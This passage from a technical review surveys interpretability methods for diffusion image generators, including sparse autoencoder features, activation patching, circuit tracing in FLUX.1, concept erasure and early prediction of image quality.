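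Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error |x − x̂|² small. With this objective alone, many features can end up "dead", meaning that they never activate. Tinaz and colleagues therefore add a second term:

loss = |e|² + α|e − ê|²

where e = x − x̂ is the error, ê is an attempt to reconstruct the error from 256 dead features, and α is 1/32.

A low error does not show that the dictionary is the right one. Another dictionary might contain the single entry (0.55, 0, 0.83), labelled "dog tag". A reading of 3.6 for this entry gives (1.98, 0, 2.99), almost the same activation. Both dictionaries would have about the same loss, whether or not the denoiser handles fur and metal separately.

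Real reconstructions are also incomplete. If x were (2, 0.5, 3), TopK would still keep only fur and metal, and the trace of grass would disappear. In runs with a prompt, Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained 37% to 65% of the variance in the activations. So they edit an image by adding feature directions to the original activations or subtracting them, rather than by using the reconstruction. This keeps reconstruction errors out of the image, but the unexplained part of the activations still influences it.

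### How features get their labels

Training produces features without labels. A common way to label a feature is to collect images that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used GPT-4o to label features in SDXL Turbo this way. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o five images without the feature, nine with progressively stronger activation, and the five with the strongest activation. They also included copies with the inactive areas covered to indicate where the feature was active. The labels included "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and the much vaguer "Handling or manipulating various objects".

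The method gave usable labels for only one of the four parts of the network the researchers studied. To test those labels, they found the 100 captions closest in meaning to each one and generated images from them. On average, the labelled feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% in the random baseline, so the labels clearly carry information. The feature did not activate in the other 40%, possibly because some labels were imprecise or because SDXL Turbo did not follow some of the captions.

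To label features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and used vision programs to name and outline the objects in each one. A feature receives an object's name if its active area overlaps the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They avoid using language models for this because these can miscount objects, misjudge spatial relations or mention things that aren't in the picture. The wording of the instructions can also influence the label.

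This procedure can also mislead because it describes every feature as a list of objects. A cartoon look has no outline, and the researchers selected their feature for it partly by inspecting the images that activated it most. The outlines contain errors too. By the end of generation, the object maps predicted from the SAE features were often more accurate than the outlines used to check them.

### What four blocks of SDXL Turbo contribute

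SDXL Turbo can finish an image in one step, so Surkov and colleagues could study its features without following them across denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn and selected the four with the largest visible effect on the image. They trained one SAE on each selected block's update (its output minus its input), using 384 million activation vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts.

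| Block | Position in the U-Net | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking side | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Unclear, perhaps more abstract information |
| up.0.0 | Expanding side | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Expanding side | Colour, texture and style |

These roles came first from looking at edited images, and users of the model already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. Measurements support the roles to some extent. Image regions that activated the same up.0.1 feature had an average colour difference of 73.8, on a scale that runs to 765. The figure was about 85 for the other blocks and 90.7 for random images. Strong edits to up.0.1 features changed pixels by 98.9 inside the feature's active area and 34.7 outside it, while for down.2.1 the figures were 128.9 and 105.6. (The table's caption lists the two areas in the opposite order,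 which contradicts the text.)

The researchers built a test called RIEBench to score interventions, using 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object or a colour. In one pair, the first prompt is "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the second describes a bunny in the same way. The program generates both images from the same noise and outlines the two animals. It then ranks features by how much their share of the total activation differs between the outlined areas. A feature that supplies 20% of the activation in the pig and 5% in the bunny scores 0.15. The program then generates the bunny again, adding the highest-ranked pig features and subtracting bunny features.

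A good edit should bring the picture closer to the new prompt without changing much else. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each edited image matched the prompt, and separately measured how much it differed from the original. They compared editing with SAE features to editing with individual neurons and to a simple steering method that transfers the complete block updates. For the same amount of visual change, the edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt best in every category except deleting objects.

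Simple steering also worked very well, however, so someone who only wants to turn the bunny into a pig may not need an SAE. As the researchers transferred more SAE features at normal strength, the result approached that of steering, except for the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE is therefore most useful for making partial edits and for showing which features are involved.

The ranking selected mostly up.0.1 features for changes of colour, material, background and style, and mostly up.0.0 features for the other categories of edit. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, even though they have dramatic effects in manual edits. This may be because the paired images share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions are already similar.

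The features also worked in SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo was distilled, but classifier-free guidance complicates edits there. Suppose a feature shifts a noise estimate by δ and the guidance strength is g. Adding the feature to the prompted run alone shifts the guided estimate by gδ, as in the earlier pixel example. Adding it to both runs gives a shift of only δ, while adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run gives (2g − 1)δ. For g = 4, these shifts are 4δ, δ and 7δ. This calculation assumes that the feature shifts both noise estimates equally, but it agrees with what Surkov and colleagues saw when they tested a tiger-texture feature. Adding it to both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength, while adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best.

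### Comparisons with random images and simpler dictionaries

Published examples of features are usually the clearest ones, so a few good pictures are weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Surkov and colleagues also scored how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, and averaged this score over many features. For each feature, they used CLIP to compare ten images chosen at random from the 5% that activated it most.

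| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57 and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89. For down.2.1, the researchers also tried principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. Its 50 strongest directions scored 0.66, about the same as neurons. The SAE's advantage was clear in three blocks and small in mid.0, the block whose role is hardest to describe.

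These baselines don't answer the objection that SAE features may reflect patterns in the images rather than anything the denoiser has learned. Shabalin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thomas Heap and others, which found that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. Images contain regular patterns before any network processes them, so an SAE might simply sort them by colour or texture. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels might reflect simple characteristics such as colour, but leave the question to future work. Training an SAE on a denoiser with random weights would provide a control, similar to the one Chen and colleagues used for their depth probes. Successful edits are some evidence against the objection, because they show that the trained network responds to the feature directions.

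### When layout and style can still change

Tinaz and colleagues used SAEs to study how features develop over a full generation. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200,000 prompts, using 50 deterministic steps. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation, for three blocks in and around the bottleneck, and for runs with and without the prompt.

To predict a layout, their program looks up the names of the objects associated with the most active features at each image position and converts them into word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then marks the positions whose embeddings are close to that of a word in the prompt, such as "church". The researchers compared the resulting maps with the outlines of objects in the finished images for 5,000 new prompts.

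In the first step, the bottleneck features predicted the layout with an IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size get this score when they share about 41% of their area. This layout prediction is rough, and the bottleneck has too few positions (8 × 8) to give a precise outline, but the predicted clean image at this point shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of generation.

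As with the depth probes, the result shows only how early the layout becomes readable. Maps that always mark the centre of the picture would be a useful comparison, because the main object in a photograph is often there.

Some features fired only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect these are artefacts, since an SAE that can't find k meaningful features may use the remaining slots to reduce its error. The features could also represent real information about position. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes on the inputs to their four SDXL Turbo blocks, and the probes identified an activation's position in the image with at least 95% accuracy.

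The editing experiments tested whether features affect the picture. To change layout, the researchers tried to move ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a book, into each quarter of the image. To change style, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, a beach scene and a painting across 1,000 prompts.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in similarity to the style | Visual change |
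|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| End | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Layout edits worked well only at the beginning of image generation, judged against the 25% of cases in which random placement would put the object in the chosen quarter. In the middle of generation, an attempt to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book, and the large book stayed where it was.

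A style edit counted as a success if CLIP similarity to the style rose at all, so even an unrelated change might succeed about half the time. The average gain in similarity is more informative, and it was three times as large in the middle as at either end. Visual change was greatest at the beginning and smallest at the end, as in the earlier cartoon example.

Edit strength varied by stage. For layout, it was set to 4,000 at the beginning, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The low setting in the middle may partly explain the failure there, and the researchers think tuning could improve the results.

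The timing of style also seems to conflict with the prompt-switching experiments by Sammani and colleagues, in which style was among the first things to become fixed. But an SAE edit acts directly on the activations, so it may still work after a new prompt can no longer change the style.

### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

A separate SAE for every step is expensive, and a single SAE for all steps has to handle activations whose typical sizes change as the noise decreases. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, addressed this problem in PixArt-alpha, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. They use one SAE per layer for all steps, but first adjust the activations:

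x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the denoising step, and their starting values come from the transformer's own step-dependent adjustments. On validation data, this design lowered the mean squared error to 0.0102, from 0.0126 for an otherwise similar SAE. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches the original's, rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. The abstract gives an error of 0.001, but the lowest error in the results table is 0.0025, on training data.

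The dictionary is also much less sparse than those for the U-Nets. It has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%, which would allow about 3,700 to be active at once. Having so many active features makes accurate reconstruction easier, but a person could hardly read such a long list as an explanation.

Huang and colleagues report features for "near", "far", "shadow" and parts of animals. For each subject, they selected 1,000 images that contained it and looked for matching features. In a dictionary this large, such a search may well find a match for almost any subject. Repeating it with 1,000 randomly chosen images would show how easily matches arise by chance.

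When Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell without special preparation, more than 99% of the features were dead, although the reconstructions could still explain over 60% of the variance. Most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions, so training concentrates on those. If one direction ranges from −100 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, a 1% error in the large one adds as much to the reconstruction error as ignoring the small one completely.

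The researchers rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance, which reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Their main SAEs cover only one-step generation from pure noise at 256 × 256 pixels, so they don't show how features develop over several steps.

They also tried a different kind of dictionary, called ITDA, whose entries are actual activations from the training data. The program adds a new entry whenever the existing ones reconstruct an activation poorly. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs, and a Gemini model rated the two kinds of feature about equally interpretable. Inspected by eye, ITDA entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. A researcher's account of what FLUX.1 represents could therefore depend on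 which dictionary they chose, and the automated score would not reflect the difference.

Edits with the FLUX.1 features worked only when the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed images for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The feature's label may accurately describe the images that activate it, but the label doesn't predict how edits with the feature will affect images from other prompts.

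### Following one feature through time

When researchers train separate SAEs for different steps, feature 1722 at one step has no built-in connection to feature 1722 at another. Tinaz and colleagues matched features afterwards by comparing the meanings of their labels. An SAE could instead learn from whole trajectories, the sequences of activations at one image position across steps. But consecutive activations are similar, so such an SAE uses much of its capacity describing content carried over from the previous step.

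Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the predictable part first. They fit a linear formula that predicts each activation from the one before it, and keep the difference:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

Suppose an activation takes the values 4, 2, 6 and 3 at four successive times, and the formula predicts half the previous value. The predictions for the last three times are 2, 1 and 3, so the differences are 0, 5 and 0. The SAE receives 4, 0, 5 and 0, which makes it obvious that something new appeared at the third time.

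The researchers applied this to the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation, using 50,000 training images. They compared it with an SAE trained on the unmodified trajectories. Both had 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per trajectory.

| Measure | With the predictable part removed | Unmodified trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, activations | 47% | 58% |
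| Variance explained, unpredictable changes | 31% | 18% |
| Features that act mainly between two neighbouring points | 64% | 4% |

Both dictionaries were trained on the same model and layer, with the same sparsity, but one described mostly what changes and the other mostly what is present. This is direct evidence that the training objective determines which features appear. The contrast in timing depends partly on how timing is measured. Without the linear formula, the shares were 59% and 37%.

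To test the timing, the researchers switched between RIEBench prompts at one of four known points and looked at the five features whose readings changed most. These features identified the correct point in 60% of 1,160 cases. For the SAE trained on unmodified trajectories, the figure was 25%, which is no better than chance.

The sparse code loses some information about timing. A linear classifier that used all of the new SAE's features found the correct point 45% of the time, while one that used the activations themselves reached at least 51%. Separate SAEs for each step reached 63%, because each of their features belongs to a known step, but they can't be used to follow a feature from one step to the next.

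Yeung and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer that takes a category label instead of a prompt. When they switched the label at one of three points, they could identify the point from five of their SAE's features 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE. The method shows when a feature changes but not which earlier features caused the change. Tools such as transcoders address that question. In Stable Diffusion, the five features also showed almost nothing about the kind of edit the new prompt had made.

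### Drawing the input that activates a feature

Szokalski and Modrzejewski also optimised images for SAE features, using the method that produced the mixed animal images. For each feature, their program starts from an image generated with that feature strengthened, then adjusts the image's latent 100 times.

For feature 9984, this produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, with different seeds and at different steps. The dataset images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, but they shared this diagonal arrangement. The arrangement would be hard to notice from the dataset images alone, and a labelling method that only names objects would miss it.

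The method could be circular, because the starting image already contains the effects of the feature, but every test without such an image produced noise. For feature 9984, strengthening the feature gave grey-beige images with no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal pattern in the final images came from the optimisation. The final images may exaggerate what the feature usually represents, because they activated it at between 7 and 10.6, while normal images reached 3 to 4.

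The optimised images also depend on the settings. Feature 14 first produced a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. With other settings it produced cables, which also appeared in the dataset images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the better settings revealed the feature's real meaning, but they chose settings by eye, and people prefer images they recognise. They examined a small number of features from one layer and did not measure interpretability numerically. In a fairer test, people would match the optimised images to dataset examples without knowing which feature each came from.

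### Removing a concept

The SAE in that work came from SAeUron, a method for removing unwanted concepts from generated images that Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja published in 2025. According to Tinaz and colleagues, SAeUron uses a single SAE for all denoising steps. It ranks features in a similar way to RIEBench, by how much more active they are for one concept than for others. Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapt its edit into the form

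F_new = F + γ f_max d

where F is the activation, d is the feature's direction and f_max is the feature's largest activation in the SAE's training data. A positive γ strengthens the concept and a negative γ weakens it. In the dog-tag example, if f_max is 4 for fur, then γ = −0.5 changes (2, 0, 3) to (0, 0, 3), which removes the fur and leaves the metal. With γ = −1 the result would be (−2, 0, 3), which may be an activation that the denoiser never encounters in normal use.

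Removing a concept is harder than adding one. Strengthening one feature may be enough to add a dog, but removing every dog requires finding all the features that can produce one. Tinaz and colleagues often saw several features active in the same region, such as the food in a bowl. Some of the concept may also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, or reach the image through a skip connection.

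Other experiments suggest that these problems matter in practice. Deleting objects was the only RIEBench category in which SAE features did not beat the simpler methods. In a common failure, the object moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing, as happened with a laptop on a lion's desk. When Shabalin and colleagues subtracted features from FLUX.1, they could remove only small details.

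This kind of edit also leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the SAE and generate the concept as before.

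## Finding which components cause what appears

An edit can add or remove a concept only if it is made in a part of the network that affects that concept. Researchers often search for such parts with activation patching, also called causal tracing.

### Activation patching

A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a red cup" and "a blue cup", and runs the model on both from the same starting noise. They then repeat the red run, but replace one component's output with that component's output from the blue run. If the cup turns blue, that output is enough to change the colour. Repeating the test for every component gives a ranking of their effects on the colour. Li and colleagues used this method to try to turn an apple into a banana, with groups of attention heads as the components.

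The ranking depends on the direction of copying. Suppose the cup turns blue when a certain signal reaches 1, and two layers each add 0.6 to it in the blue run and nothing in the red run. Copying one layer's output from the blue run into the red run raises the signal only to 0.6, so the cup stays red and neither layer seems to matter. Copying one layer's output from the red run into the blue run lowers the signal from 1.2 to 0.6, so the cup is no longer blue and both layers seem essential. If each layer added 1.2 instead, the first copy would turn the cup blue and the second would leave it blue.

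### Where Stable Diffusion keeps a style

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used patching to look for the components of Stable Diffusion that control styles, objects, colours and actions. They started with captions such as "A dog in the style of van gogh" and added random noise to the numbers that represent the artist's name, so the model no longer followed that part of the caption. They then restored the U-Net's 70 layers one at a time, replacing the layer's output at every denoising step with its output from a run without the added noise. They used CLIP to score how well each new image matched the original caption. To decide what score counted as a success, they asked people to judge images for ten prompts per attribute.

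Many layers could restore the missing attribute, especially on the expanding side of the U-Net, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the bottleneck restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

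These results may not show where the model stores its knowledge of Van Gogh. A layer's output in the normal run also reflects the partly finished picture, which by then already looks like a Van Gogh. Copying that output could bring the style back even if the layer's own weights contain nothing about it. In a further test that fits this explanation, the researchers added noise to the encoding of the whole prompt, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original image.

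The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Only one place in its 12 blocks restored the attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers used this finding to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix, which changes one weight matrix W in that layer by minimising

Σ|Wk − v|² + λ|W − W'|²

Here k is the matrix's input for the caption to be changed, v is the output it should give instead, and W' is the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. In an example with single numbers, if W' = 2, k = 1, v = 0 and λ = 0.1, the best W is 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18, so the output falls from 2 to about 0.18.

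Editing the encoder's first self-attention layer takes less than a second and can remove an artist's style or replace an outdated fact. After an edit about the US president, the CLIP score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and the score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23. The same edit in the other self-attention layers had little effect, which is good evidence that the first layer plays a special role in this encoder.

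Other encoders may not have one such place. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) removed concepts from text-to-video models by editing the T5 encoder, and found that the best layer to edit depended on the concept. Their method, which chooses the layer automatically, reduced the share of frames showing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8% in one model, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method.

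### A different test gives a different answer

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that causal tracing failed to locate knowledge in newer models such as SDXL and DeepFloyd. They replaced it with LocoGen, which intervenes in the U-Net's cross-attention layers and measures the direct effect on the image. They found that a small fraction of the layers controlled styles, objects and facts, and they could edit the model by changing those layers' weights.

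The 2023 work found knowledge spread across the U-Net and little role for cross-attention, while the 2024 work found it in a few cross-attention layers. Both results can be right because causal tracing finds layers whose output can restore a picture, while LocoGen finds layers where the prompt affects the picture. LocoGen also intervenes only in cross-attention, so it can't find anything elsewhere. A claim that a model "stores" a style in a certain layer is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

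Neither test covers details that the prompt leaves open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, 2026) argue that adding "female" to a prompt may hide the mechanism that determines a person's gender when the prompt is only "a photo of a person". They generated images from such prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled the results with a classifier and trained linear probes on each layer. Probes on self-attention layers generally predicted gender better than probes on cross-attention layers, and the best probes were on layers near the bottleneck.

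They also pushed the activations of two to four of these layers along the directions the probes had found. Their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087. For two groups, this is equivalent to going from a 90:10 split to about 56:44. The selected layers affect the outcome, but they aren't the only place to intervene, since DiffLens, which edits the bottleneck, reached 0.046.

### Uneven layers in diffusion transformers

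*FairFlow* applies patching to FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3, using pairs of prompts that name the same occupation but a different gender or race. The researchers copied one layer's output at the image positions from one prompt's run into the other's during the early part of generation (t from 1.0 to 0.7). They then measured how similar the result looked to the first prompt's image. The similarity peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 of FLUX.1 Dev, counting its 57 layers from 0. The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, and the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. Because the measure compares whole pictures, a layer could score well by transferring the pose or background instead of the person's gender.

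The selected layers also differ in their attention patterns. In the earliest layers, attention spreads across the whole image, which the researchers associate with rough structure. Layer 18 of FLUX.1 Dev and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3 take in the most information from the word that names the gender or race. The researchers measure this by multiplying each attention weight by the size of the word's value vector, which avoids one weakness of ordinary heat maps. In the late layers, attention spreads widely again. Layer 26 of FLUX.1 Dev shows little of either pattern, and any role assigned to it is a guess.

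To test whether the selection mattered, the researchers learned edits that make the people shown for neutral occupation prompts more varied, and applied these edits in different layers of Stable Diffusion 3. A score of 1 means all groups appear equally often.

| Layers edited | Gender | Race | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
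| Selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Editing random layers gave about two thirds of the improvement. So some layers matter more than others, but layers outside the few that the patching test selected also help control gender and race. The edits at least partly address Zaleska and colleagues' objection, because they worked on prompts that don't specify gender or race, even though the layers were found using prompts that do.

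The experiments also showed that the image positions influence the text positions. In Stable Diffusion 3, the internal text representation of a neutral prompt soon grew closer to that of a stereotyped prompt, and editing only the image positions moved it back.

### A toolkit for these experiments

Many of these experiments require similar code, and differences in that code make results harder to compare. Prakash and colleagues built DreamReader to run them in a common format. A researcher lists the prompts, components, denoising steps and type of intervention in a configuration file. The program can scale, remove or corrupt activations at each of the listed components and steps, and rank the effects. It also saves the random seeds and settings so that someone else can repeat the run. TransformerLens, a popular library for this kind of experiment, is designed for language models. Another library,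 nnsight, also supports diffusion models, but researchers have to write more of the experiment themselves.

DreamReader can also transfer an edit between models. Prakash and colleagues found a direction in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained a small network to translate it into the activations of the original model, and applied it there. They show only a few examples. In their glasses experiment, the edit that worked best for Jack Sparrow also lowered the image's CLIP match with the prompt from 0.32 to 0.25, which is a reason to check what else an edit changes.

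### From layers to individual features

Patching can show that a layer matters, but the layer's output may contain hundreds of active features. Mazur and colleagues traced influence between individual features in FLUX.1 Schnell using circuit tracing, a method first developed for language models.

The main obstacle is the MLP in each block. An SAE can list the features in an MLP's output, but it doesn't show how earlier features produced them. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input:

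z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input after an adjustment for the denoising step, z holds the activations of the transcoder's features, and ŷ is the predicted output. Training penalises both prediction errors and large activations, so few features are active at once. Each input has 3,072 numbers and each transcoder has 49,152 features. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for the image positions and one for the text positions in each of the first 16 blocks. Training a group of six transcoders took about ten hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

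Replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders preserved the images' overall composition and style but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. The average cosine similarity between the final latents was 0.78. The transcoders are good enough to study, but they don't fully reproduce the model.

### How attribution works

To explain one feature, the program records a run at a single denoising step and then holds several things fixed: the attention weights, the scaling in the normalisation layers and the set of active features. It also adds each transcoder's prediction error back as a constant, so the modified model gives the same output as the original for this input. All that remains is addition and multiplication by known numbers. The target feature's reading before the ReLU is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the model's inputs, plus a constant.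 An earlier feature contributes

z × (g · d)

where z is its activation, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and g describes how much the target's reading would change if the numbers in the stream changed at that point. (The formula leaves out a fixed scaling factor in each block.) One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each number affects the result, gives g for every layer and position.

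Take the red feature for the prompt "a white stop sign", with made-up numbers. Suppose g = (0.4, −1.3) at both words. A "stop sign" feature with activation 5 and direction (0, −1) contributes 5 × 1.3 = 6.5. A "white" feature with activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 5 × (0.24 − 1.04) = −4. If everything else adds 0.5, the reading is 3 and the red feature is active. Without the "stop sign" feature, the reading would be −3.5 and the ReLU would set the red feature to zero.

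The "stop sign" feature has causes of its own, so the program repeats the calculation for earlier features. Because tracing all of them would take too long, it traces 50 at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the target along the paths found so far. It stops after at most 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100. For features it found but didn't trace, the program combines their contributions into error terms.

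The resulting graphs are still far too large to read. For a feature at an image position, the median graph has 10,356 nodes, or 900 after combining nodes that represent the same feature at different positions. The program then prunes the graph, treating text and image positions separately. It keeps the most influential features that together account for 80% of the influence, then the links that account for 98% of what remains. The median pruned graph has 310 nodes and 16,297 links. Mazur and colleagues looked at 50 to 100 nodes in each graph and grouped features that were active on the same words, so the final explanation also depends on their judgement.

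### How far to trust a graph

The sum is exact only while attention stays fixed. In the real model, removing a feature can change where later layers attend. Mazur and colleagues checked 86 graphs by removing features one at a time from the original FLUX.1 Schnell and measuring the effect on other features. They compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking the graph predicted. The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. The graphs predict fairly well which effects will be large, but many individual predictions are wrong.

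Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information attention carried but not why the model attended to that place. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, so even a perfect graph would not explain a whole image. The graphs also leave out everything after block 16, including all the single-stream blocks, and these later blocks could change or cancel an effect before it reaches the image.

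### Correcting the red stop sign

Interventions avoid part of this last problem, because the edited generation runs through all the remaining blocks and people judge the finished image. Mazur and colleagues tested their explanation of the red stop sign by suppressing the red image feature in the graph, either alone or together with three text features that linked the object to red. They multiplied the activations by −80, so an activation of 3 became −240. This is an extreme change, because activations are never negative in normal use.

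On the stop sign, ladybug and pomegranate prompts, suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour in a minority of images. Suppressing all four features produced it in 26 to 30 of the 30 images per prompt.

However, four features might have a larger effect than one regardless of which are chosen, so the researchers compared different ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each. An annotator saw each edited image next to the original without knowing which selection method had been used.

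| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

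The graph features did much better than the red feature alone, but their lead over features chosen by co-activation was only 5.4 points, or 13 of 240 images, which was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points, though the gap was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images for one prompt, a blue strawberry on a white plate, but destroyed the object in only about three images across the other seven prompts. Removing the link to red may have removed the strawberry because redness is a large part of what makes the fruit recognisable.

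The advantage was larger in other models, where only the vision-language model labelled the images. Among originally red images, the graph features in FLUX.1 Dev produced the requested colour in 81.9%, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 31.3%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they produced the requested colour in 65.7%, compared with 41.4% for co-activation, but destroyed a third of the objects. Someone who only wants to correct a colour on FLUX.1 Schnell could probably use co-activation, which needs no graph. The graph adds an explanation of why the selected features matter.

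### Cases where the explanation was incomplete

Tracing was less successful for some other common errors. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the blue feature contained weak contributions from red text features. Mazur and colleagues suspected that these could turn the wrong object red. When they amplified the red features by a factor of 30 on similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of images, but in 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead. The features can therefore spread red to other parts of the picture, but they are much weaker in ordinary images, so the test doesn't show that they cause the error there.

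The mismatch was clearer for counting. The graph for "five red apples" included text features for most numbers from two to eight, which suggested that the model's representation of "five" was too vague. If so, amplifying the "five" features should have brought the count closer to five. On prompts that asked for five objects, images averaged 5.31 objects without an intervention and 6.44 with "five" amplified. Amplifying "three" gave an average of 4.33, and amplifying "seven" gave 8.05. Amplifying the features for a larger number therefore produced more objects, but didn't set an exact count.

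Given the prompt "a room without a cat", the unmodified model left out the cat in only 8.75% of images. Text features for emptiness were active on the word "without", but amplifying them raised the figure to just 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. The text positions seem to represent the negation, but that representation has little effect on the image.

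Mazur and colleagues found their cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested an explanation they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked, so the published cases include failures. But the cases are not a random sample of the model's errors, so readers can't tell from them how often a graph would lead to a testable explanation for an error someone else picked.

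## Watching a generation while it runs

Circuit tracing takes far longer than generating the image, so it is too slow to guide intervention during a generation. Often it is enough to predict how the image will turn out, without knowing why. A program can make this prediction from the decoded intermediate images or from the activations, and several recent experiments compare the two.

### Predicting quality after a fifth of the steps

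People often generate several images from one prompt with different seeds and keep the best. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to find the best seed before the images are finished. Their method, Probe-Select, runs every seed for 20% of the steps, predicts each final image's quality score from the denoiser's activations, and finishes only the most promising image. If N seeds start, K continue and the choice comes after a fraction η of the steps, the cost compared with finishing every image is

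η + (1 − η)K/N

With five seeds, one of which continues, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, a saving of 64%.

The quality scores come from automatic evaluators such as ImageReward, which was trained on human comparisons of images. The researchers generated 500,000 images with each of four generators and used 90% of them to train the probes. For evaluators that use the prompt, the probe also receives an encoding of it.

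Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, use attention maps instead. They had noticed that when FLUX.1 left the building blocks out of a playroom scene, the early map for those words was spread across the picture rather than concentrated in one area. Their probe, a small convolutional network trained on images from 15,000 prompts, makes its prediction at step 5 of 25. A prediction takes 0.05 seconds and a full generation takes 14.7 seconds, so choosing among ten seeds takes 42.6 seconds instead of 147.

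The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and final scores for one generator from each paper. Both probes were trained to predict ImageReward.

| Steps completed | Probe-Select (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large) | Diffusion Probe (FLUX.1 Dev) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.78 | – |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.78 |

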